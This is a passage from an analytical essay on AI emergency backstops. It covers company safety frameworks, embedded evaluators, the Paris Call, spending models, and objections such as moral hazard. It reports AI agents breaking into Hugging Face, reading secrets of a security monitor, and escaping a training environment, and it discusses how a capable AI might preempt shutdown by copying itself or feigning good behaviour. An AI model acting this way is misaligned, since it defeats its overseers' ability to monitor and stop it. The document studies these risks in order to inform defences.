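Like the others, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is based on dangerous levels of capability. Google DeepMind commits to detecting when a model reaches such a level and to preparing "proactive mitigation plans" for that point. These plans apply when a model becomes capable of severe harm, which should be well before it causes any. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement, partly because it raises the standard of security against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the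 commentary finds the new section on governance thin and says Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic says it keeps its policy narrow to focus on the most central measures against catastrophic risk, and it deals with legal requirements elsewhere. That is a fair way to organise documents, but an employee or regulator who wants to know what would happen in an emergency has to look in more than one place.

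Anthropic also says it stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need because it found fixed lists too rigid. AI is developing too fast for anyone to know in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which measures will contain it. The company now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue, without prescribing how.

This reasoning is persuasive for safeguards but much less so for emergency procedures. The right filter for next year's model depends on what that model can do. But a developer could decide today who may switch a model off outside working hours and which number to call at the cloud company that hosts it. Those arrangements could stay the same through several generations of models because they don't depend on the models' capabilities.

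Secrecy is a better excuse for leaving details out of a public document. Attackers could read a full response plan, and it could end up in a model's training data. But a company could still publish the job title of the person with authority to stop a run, the date of the last drill and how long the staff took, without helping an attacker much.

Some of the gaps reflect the state of the field. Anthropic calls its outside reviews of Risk Reports an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for them. It requires a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also ask for one.

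### How far the promises bind

California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or much sooner if there is imminent danger to life. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the law before it passed, developers must also keep the commitments in their published frameworks or pay a penalty.

Penalizing companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise little. Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" review what it learned after an incident, "if needed", a commitment that would be hard to break. A company that promised to stop any dangerous run within an hour would protect people better but risk more fines.

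The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's voluntary policy generally does not specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works before relying on it. Two managers could follow the same text and reach opposite decisions about whether to rely on a filter that stopped 90% of attacks and missed 10%. The critique concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", but praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

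Companies can also rewrite voluntary policies. OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic's most demanding commitments, including those to delay development, now also depend on what its competitors do.

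In December 2025, Anthropic welcomed California's law because companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments as competition grew. Two months later, it openly dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anyone relying on a company's emergency promise therefore has good reason to check which document contains it.

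Anthropic largely checks its own compliance with its safety policy. In 2024 it reported several small breaches, which it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of tests finished three days late, for example, and others lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The company now plans to commission an outside review about once a year, which will check whether it followed its procedures but not whether those procedures improve safety.

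California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's figure is an allegation, and he may define loss of control much more broadly than most researchers do. But even if only a fraction of those incidents were serious, OpenAI's staff have had far more occasions to use their response plan than the public knew about.

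### Grades and inspections from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, had independent experts assess seven AI companies for the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The assessment covered 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company did better than a D in "existential safety", the area that includes plans for keeping control of AI systems at least as capable as people. None had offered a safety plan with figures for how much risk the company would accept or how far its safeguards would reduce it.

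The experts graded the companies before Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their legal frameworks, so the grades do not cover current policies. The complaint about missing numbers still applies to the response plans. A company could, for example, promise that staff will stop a run within 30 minutes in nine out of ten unannounced drills. Outsiders could check the promise, and the company would learn early if it could not keep it.

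In an index based largely on what companies disclose, a well-written plan can earn a good grade even if it would fail in practice. METR has tried to look beyond disclosures. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, which it used to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

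Assessing internal agents makes sense, since the agents in the July break-in were internal too. But the assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, and the agents broke into Hugging Face almost four months later. Yearly or even quarterly inspections can miss a whole generation of models.

### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor who works inside a company could notice changes between inspections. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

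Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
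| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss in the later stages of training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults |

Apollo has published the most about its terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that difficult tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not answer.

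OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

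OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks highly of the four organisations and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He still suspects that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge, because its announcement mentioned only its commitments under the White House Accord.

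The limits on conversation seem to matter in practice. In May 2026, for example, one OpenAI team saw warning signs that an assessor might have heard about over lunch or from a Slack channel. An assessor who had to request documents would first have needed to know that there was something to request.

OpenAI describes the four assessments as covering alignment, monitoring and the behaviour of models in training. Better monitoring would help staff notice a failure sooner, but no assessor's stated task includes checking how quickly OpenAI can stop a model, or whether the people on call know they are allowed to stop it. METR or Apollo could test both in an afternoon by watching an unannounced drill, if OpenAI agreed to hold one.

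### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ITPro reports that OpenAI describes its embedded assessors as partly a way to meet its Accord commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls.

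The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France initiated, deals more directly with failures. Its signers promise early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies also agreed to shut down their systems when things go wrong. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes as plain a promise about shutdown in the policies compared above.

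Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the list of signers that the Canadian prime minister's office published on the day of the launch, 9 November:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Other organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

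The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the launch meeting, but neither country is on the Canadian list. The Call remains open to new signers.

Little in the Call is enforceable. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

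Shared alerts could be useful even without penalties, because companies often gain from warning one another. In July, a shared channel would have given OpenAI and Hugging Face, both signatories, a place to compare evidence. OpenAI would still have had to discover from its own records that its agents were responsible.

Some companies have not signed the Call, which limits how far an alert would travel. If an agent escaped from a signer's network and moved to Google's cloud, the Call would not oblige Google to pass on what it saw. Google might do so anyway to protect its customers, but engineers at both companies would still have to find the right person to call while the agent was spreading.

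## The case for spending on backstops, and how much

Drills, emergency staff and spare computing power cost money that a developer could instead spend on making its models safer. Engineers in dangerous industries usually pay for both prevention and backstops, an approach they call layered defence. No safeguard is perfect, and a second one can catch some of what the first misses.

### What a second layer adds

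Let p be the probability that prevention fails, and q the probability that the backstop then works. A catastrophe happens only if both fail, so its probability is p(1 − q). If p is 5% and q is 30%, the risk falls from 5% to 3.5%, even though the backstop fails more often than it works.

This calculation assumes that whatever defeats prevention leaves the backstop intact. If the same flaw also disabled the backstop in half of all prevention failures (a common-cause failure), the backstop would have its 30% chance of working only in the other half. It would then work 15% of the time overall, which halves the benefit and lowers the risk only to 4.25%.

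| Backstop | Risk if it is independent of prevention | Risk if the same flaw disables it in half of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One that works 30% of the time | 3.5% | 4.25% |
| Two of these | 2.45% | 3.73% |
| One that otherwise always works | 0% | 2.5% |

Two backstops with the shared flaw protect people less than one without it. Adding more equipment with that flaw cannot bring the risk below 2.5%, so making backstops independent matters more than having more of them.

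AI developers have good reason to worry that a backstop could fail along with the AI system it guards against. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents read secrets belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A shutdown command that relied on the same network might have failed when staff needed it. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may also share that agent's blind spots. A physical switch on the power supply is less exposed to these flaws, and a hospital's paper records share almost nothing with the AI systems.

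The layers are also linked because a system that gets past alignment training, testing and monitoring is probably more capable or more deceptive than most, and so harder to shut down. Drills with a cooperative model will therefore make q look higher than it is.

### Turning risk into a budget

US government agencies commonly value a safety measure at about $10 million for each death it is expected to prevent. This "value of a statistical life" is a value placed on small changes in risk, not on a particular person's life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

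Cutting everyone's risk by one in 10,000 (0.01 percentage points) is therefore worth $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion for the 340 million people in the United States.

If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, the independent backstop in the example cuts each person's risk of dying by 1.5 percentage points. By the same method, that reduction is worth $51 trillion, well above the country's yearly output of about $31 trillion. The method doesn't work for risks this large, because people cannot pay more than they have.

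This kind of calculation works better for judging a particular programme. A $1 billion programme would be worth its price if it lowered every American's risk of death by about three in ten million. If the catastrophe would kill one person in ten rather than everyone, the programme would have to lower the catastrophe's probability by ten times as much.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built this reasoning into a model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In the model, a typical person spends a share of their income each year on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest. After some years, either AI kills everyone or the danger ends. The person cares only about their own future.

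Spending lowers the risk according to the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is the amount spent, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could at most remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on reducing it.

His baseline case assumes that the initial risk is 1%, the period lasts ten years, and spending could remove half the risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of the average American's consumption.

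Spending is optimal when the expected lives saved by another dollar are worth as much as the consumption given up. At that point, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, the risk itself, and the value of life in years of consumption. With cautious values, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. The full baseline solution is much larger, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

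| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

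When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller, as in the 80% case, because less money is needed. If spending is ineffective enough, the best budget is zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

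However, the larger percentages do not fit Jones's own value of life. Giving up 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, at $85,000 of GDP per head. It would lower each person's risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model uses income per decade to calculate how much risk the spending removes, but income per year to convert the value of life into income. This overstates the value of life tenfold. With matching units, optimal spending would be zero in the baseline case and 15.8% of GDP for an initial risk of 10%.

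A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs about $8,500 a person, so to be worthwhile it must lower the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the initial risk is 1%, the spending must remove about a twelfth of it. If the risk is 10%, removing less than a hundredth is enough. Jones's broader conclusion therefore still holds. A large budget can make sense even for people who care nothing about future generations, but only if the spending is effective. Gan's model of computing power depends just as heavily on how productive safety research is.

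Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little sense that this was the right amount. Still, the response shows that a rich country will accept a large loss to reduce a risk people can see, though it may not do so for one they only read about.

### Estimates of the risk

The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It invited 19,874 people who published at leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at about 18%, because some respondents gave very high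 figures.

Individual estimates vary even more. Those below come from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and from Alexander. The two group estimates for 2100 come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

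| Who | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "Doom" | No date | 10% is "not unreasonable"; on another occasion, 10% to 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level | 50% |
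| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | AI kills everyone | No date | About 80% |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI forecasting systems | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2050 | Below 5% |

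These figures cannot simply be averaged, because people were estimating different events over different periods. Someone might survive a permanent loss of human power, so the survey's 10% is not a 10% chance of death.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The two milestones sound similar, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a further objection, that the previous survey, by asking about extinction in this way, promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

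People who reply may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it used. It is unclear whether these problems make the 10% too high or too low.

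Experts would be divided even in a perfect sample. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders cannot defer to an expert consensus because the experts don't agree.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that expressing the risk as a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. They add that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. Hinton seems to agree that such estimates are unreliable, since he says nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

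This is a strong reason not to calculate a precise budget, but a weaker reason to spend almost nothing. If the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right, halving the risk would be worth about $6,000 per American, or $2 trillion in total, though somewhat less in practice because many people alive today will die of other causes before 2100. If the concerned experts' estimate of 20% is right, halving the risk would be worth more than a hundred times as much. Either sum would justify spending far more than companies do now, if someone knew how to halve the risk.

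The survey's estimates are also probably too low to use as the initial risk in Jones's model. His figure is the risk if nobody spends anything on precautions, whereas most forecasters probably allow for the precautions they expect.

### What nuclear and oil companies bought after disasters

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its diesel generators started as intended, but the tsunami then flooded almost all of them, along with batteries and electrical switchgear, and three reactors melted down. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but nearly all were in places that a single wave could reach.

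A year after the Fukushima accident, US regulators ordered plants to prepare to cool their reactors without the grid or their built-in generators. Operators bought portable pumps, generators and hoses, and stored them at each plant, protected from local hazards. They also opened two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can send more equipment to any plant within 24 hours. Most plants had finished by the end of 2016. The industry puts the cost of all its changes after the accident at about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million a reactor.

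No American plant has yet needed this equipment to prevent a meltdown. When a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid in August 2020, its built-in generators worked. The purchase may still have been sensible. Fukushima cost Japan about $200 billion by official estimates, so $4 billion is a fair price for removing a 2% chance of one such accident.

Oil companies learned a similar lesson from the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. The well's backstop was a blowout preventer on the seabed, with blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. But pressure from the blowout had buckled the pipe, so the blades could not cut it cleanly. BP had to build a suitable cap while oil was escaping, and the well leaked for 87 days.

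That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell promised $1 billion for a joint containment system. Their Marine Well Containment Company had a first version ready in February 2011, ten months after the explosion. It can start moving equipment within a day, although capping a well would take longer. Regulators helped by refusing to approve new deepwater wells unless the operator had access to containment equipment. In a 2012 exercise, they made the company lower its cap to the seabed, nearly 7,000 feet down. The system has not yet had to stop a real blowout. BP's accident cost it more than $65 billion, so the original $1 billion would be worth paying to avert a 2% chance of another.

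AI companies could copy the shared depots and the drills. For example, they could jointly pay for a team with contacts at every large cloud company and tools for tracing runaway agents, and a regulator could require each company to have access to the team before training its next model. But an AI system might find a way around the measures meant to contain it, unlike a leaking well. The oil and nuclear industries also bought their equipment after their disasters, and an AI company might not get that chance.

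### What AI companies spend now

The $4 billion that nuclear operators spent is about 0.5% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing power. Figures for AI companies' safety spending are incomplete, and the available ones do not separate backstops from prevention.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred people. The estimate was rough and was made before Anthropic began moving engineers to safety work. Anthropic used 6% of its research computing power for safety, but that figure covers a single week, so it is no more reliable.

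Spending is harder to compare. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* cites worldwide AI safety funding of $100 million to $200 million, compared with at least $200 billion for making AI more capable. The safety figure dates from 2023 and is now much too low, since OpenAI has promised $1 billion for cyberdefence alone. But even $1 billion in a single year would be about 0.3% of the $310 billion Jones recommends.

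### Where the next dollar does most

Lee wants governments to match their budgets to the risks they acknowledge. By his figures, the United States spends 8,000 times as much on its military as on AI safety, and he infers that its leaders must think the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Readers of his letter objected that a large risk does not justify a large budget if extra money barely reduces it, and one asked what the money would buy.

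Lee replies that uncertainty is a reason to spend. If there is an even chance that money reduces AI risk as well as it reduces military risk, then spending on AI risk does, on average, at least half as much good as military spending. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a government choose between projects. Backstops have an advantage here because many of them, such as hospital generators, can be bought now at a known price, unlike a solution to alignment. Lee also suggests a "war chest" to compensate workers and buy businesses that would otherwise go bankrupt if governments had to shut AI down.

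The layered-defence formula gives a rule for dividing money between prevention and the backstop. If the two fail independently, the next dollar reduces the overall risk more when it is spent on the layer whose chance of failing it would cut by the larger percentage.

Suppose the company in the earlier example, where p is 5% and q is 30%, has $100 million left to spend. Spending it on prevention would lower p to 4.9%, while spending it on the backstop would raise q to 32%. The table also includes a third option, separating the layers, which would reduce the share of failures in which a shared flaw disables the backstop from 50% to 40%.

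| Use of the $100 million | Risk if the layers are independent | Risk if they share a flaw in half of failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 4.25% |
| Better prevention | 3.43% | 4.17% |
| Stronger backstop | 3.40% | 4.20% |
| Separating the layers | No change | 4.10% |

The amounts of improvement are invented, but they show that a stronger backstop can be the better purchase when the layers are independent and the worse one when they share a flaw. If they do share a flaw, moving the shutdown controls onto a separate network may do more good than either purchase.

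The first dollars spent on a neglected layer usually achieve the most. A developer that has never timed an unannounced shutdown would probably learn a lot from its first drill and much less from its tenth. But if a system could outwit every responder, q may stay near zero no matter how much anyone spends on backstops, in which case the next dollar should go to prevention.

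## Objections to backstops, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no backstop against superintelligence can work. Other critics accept that backstops can work but expect them to make developers careless or to cause harm directly.

### Would a dangerous system defeat them first?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a chance to shut it down. It could foresee a shutdown attempt and act first, for example by copying itself to other computers or by behaving well until it no longer needed anyone's permission to run.

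The best reply is that weaker systems will probably fail earlier, when people can still stop them. For example, engineers using ordinary tools eventually shut down the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Each such success limits the damage and gives researchers evidence to study before they build anything stronger.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker system may cause a disaster first, but they doubt that people would draw the right lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they had to build better defensive AI quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Covid-19, which may have started with a laboratory leak. That possibility alone could have justified banning experiments that make viruses deadlier, yet such research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

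They also think AI developers cannot yet learn from failures as engineers do. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, another supplement, describes how air crash investigators traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack in a single fan blade. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI traced the July break-in partly to faults in its training, a stronger response than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in earlier years. Amodei cited the attack when he called for slower development. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and another OpenAI model escaped from its training environment in September.

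Lessons from weak systems may also not apply to strong ones, though how much this matters depends on the backstop. A more capable system still cannot interfere directly with a power switch that has no network connection, but it might persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores a backstop that would rely on the system's own abilities. Developers would give an AI system the goal of pressing a button that shuts it down, and put the button outside an inner sandbox. The first system able to break out would press the button, which would both stop it and warn its developers. The paper sketches an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, provided that four conditions hold:

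- The developers anticipated every dangerous ability when they designed the sandbox.
- They finish testing a system that can break out, but is not yet dangerous, before they try a stronger one.
- That system presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI resumed much of its training within weeks of the July break-in.

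Even an excellent backstop cannot work forever. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that ever more powerful systems would require ever more reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. If a dangerous system tries to escape once a year and each attempt has a 99% chance of being stopped, the chance that the backstop stops every attempt is about 90% over ten years but only 37% over a century. Ten years could still be very valuable if researchers used them to solve alignment. So although the argument is a good reason not to build a superintelligence and rely on an off switch to keep it safe, it does not justify going without one today.

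### The climb to Armageddon

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) assumes that AI could destroy humanity and argues that safety measures may make this outcome worse. In the paper's analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

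Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
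4. **Common decency:** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises are false in that case.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, one of which comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a brief imbalance could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

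"Holists" consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that later AI disasters are not certain, as the later attacks are in this example, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent them.

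Only the third reply, mitigation, concerns backstops. It proposes limiting the harm from a failure instead of making failure less likely, like putting a net under a climber instead of giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs, unless it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. But they doubt that mitigation can do much against the worst disasters, because damage is much easier to cause than to undo, and nothing can bring back the dead.

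The third premise is sometimes true of backstops. A hospital's paper records do not help anyone build a stronger model, but a tested off switch might persuade investors or regulators to allow one. The definition of failure matters too. If a backstop keeps an accident's death toll below 10,000, the accident no longer counts as the first failure, so the first one that does will probably involve a more powerful system.

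The second premise is much weaker for backstops, because they reduce the harm done by a system of a given power. Suppose damage rises with the square of AI's power. Without a backstop, the first failure comes at a power of 10 and does 100 units of damage. With a backstop, developers reach a power of 12, where a failure would otherwise do 144 units. The backstop is still worth having if it prevents more than 31% of that damage.

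Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which would raise average damage. By the same formula, a failure certain to come at a power of 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of 5 or 15 does 125 on average. They do not show that real backstops have this effect. They accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the cliff, could both prevent falls and soften them, and might be "a great idea".

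The objection that backstops remove useful warnings is strongest against a backstop that handles small failures well and large ones badly. Such a backstop would prevent the minor disasters that might have frightened people into stopping, then fail in a major one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. Fewer accidents would make that support harder to win.

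Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that this would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch and a huge one might come too late. They would rather use public anger over jobs lost to AI. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to work harder at turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened.

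On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Cappelen and colleagues' paper on the doomed climber overlooks the main proposal of people like Yudkowsky, which is to stop climbing. A backstop that makes a pause possible, such as a safety reserve, likewise does not help anyone climb higher.

A failure that a backstop contains can also serve as a warning if the company has to report it, whereas the public sees nothing when prevention succeeds. The July break-in killed nobody and still changed the debate about slowing AI development. Publishing such incidents would therefore answer much of what remains of the argument.

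### Do backstops make developers careless?

A developer that trusts its off switch might release a model it would otherwise hold back. Economists call this moral hazard: taking more risk because one is protected from the consequences. The independent backstop in the earlier example, which works 30% of the time, would bring no benefit if it made the developer so careless that prevention failed just over 7% of the time instead of 5%. With a backstop that works 80% of the time, prevention would have to fail 25% of the time before the benefit disappeared.

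The best-known evidence on moral hazard comes from cars. US regulations of 1966 required all vehicles to have seat belts and other safety devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the regulations and found no benefit from them. He concluded that drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly and had more accidents, though less harmful ones. Robertson (1977), a critique of the study, summarised its finding as extra deaths among people outside the cars offsetting the lives saved inside them.

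Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices appeared to save far more lives than the riskier driving took. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no riskier driving.

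Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), studied American states that began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times. They separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom seat belts could affect only by changing how others drove. When more people wore belts, deaths inside cars fell, while deaths among the other groups did not change significantly. Some earlier studies had probably confused cause and effect, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

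In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says he never opposed wearing seat belts. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and disagree only about the size of the effect.

The effect may be larger when people compete. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A racing driver can use a safer car to drive faster, and an AI company with a better off switch could similarly release its systems earlier.

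People can also take more risks when they are protected, even if they aren't competing. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. It was unclear whether this led to more infections overall.

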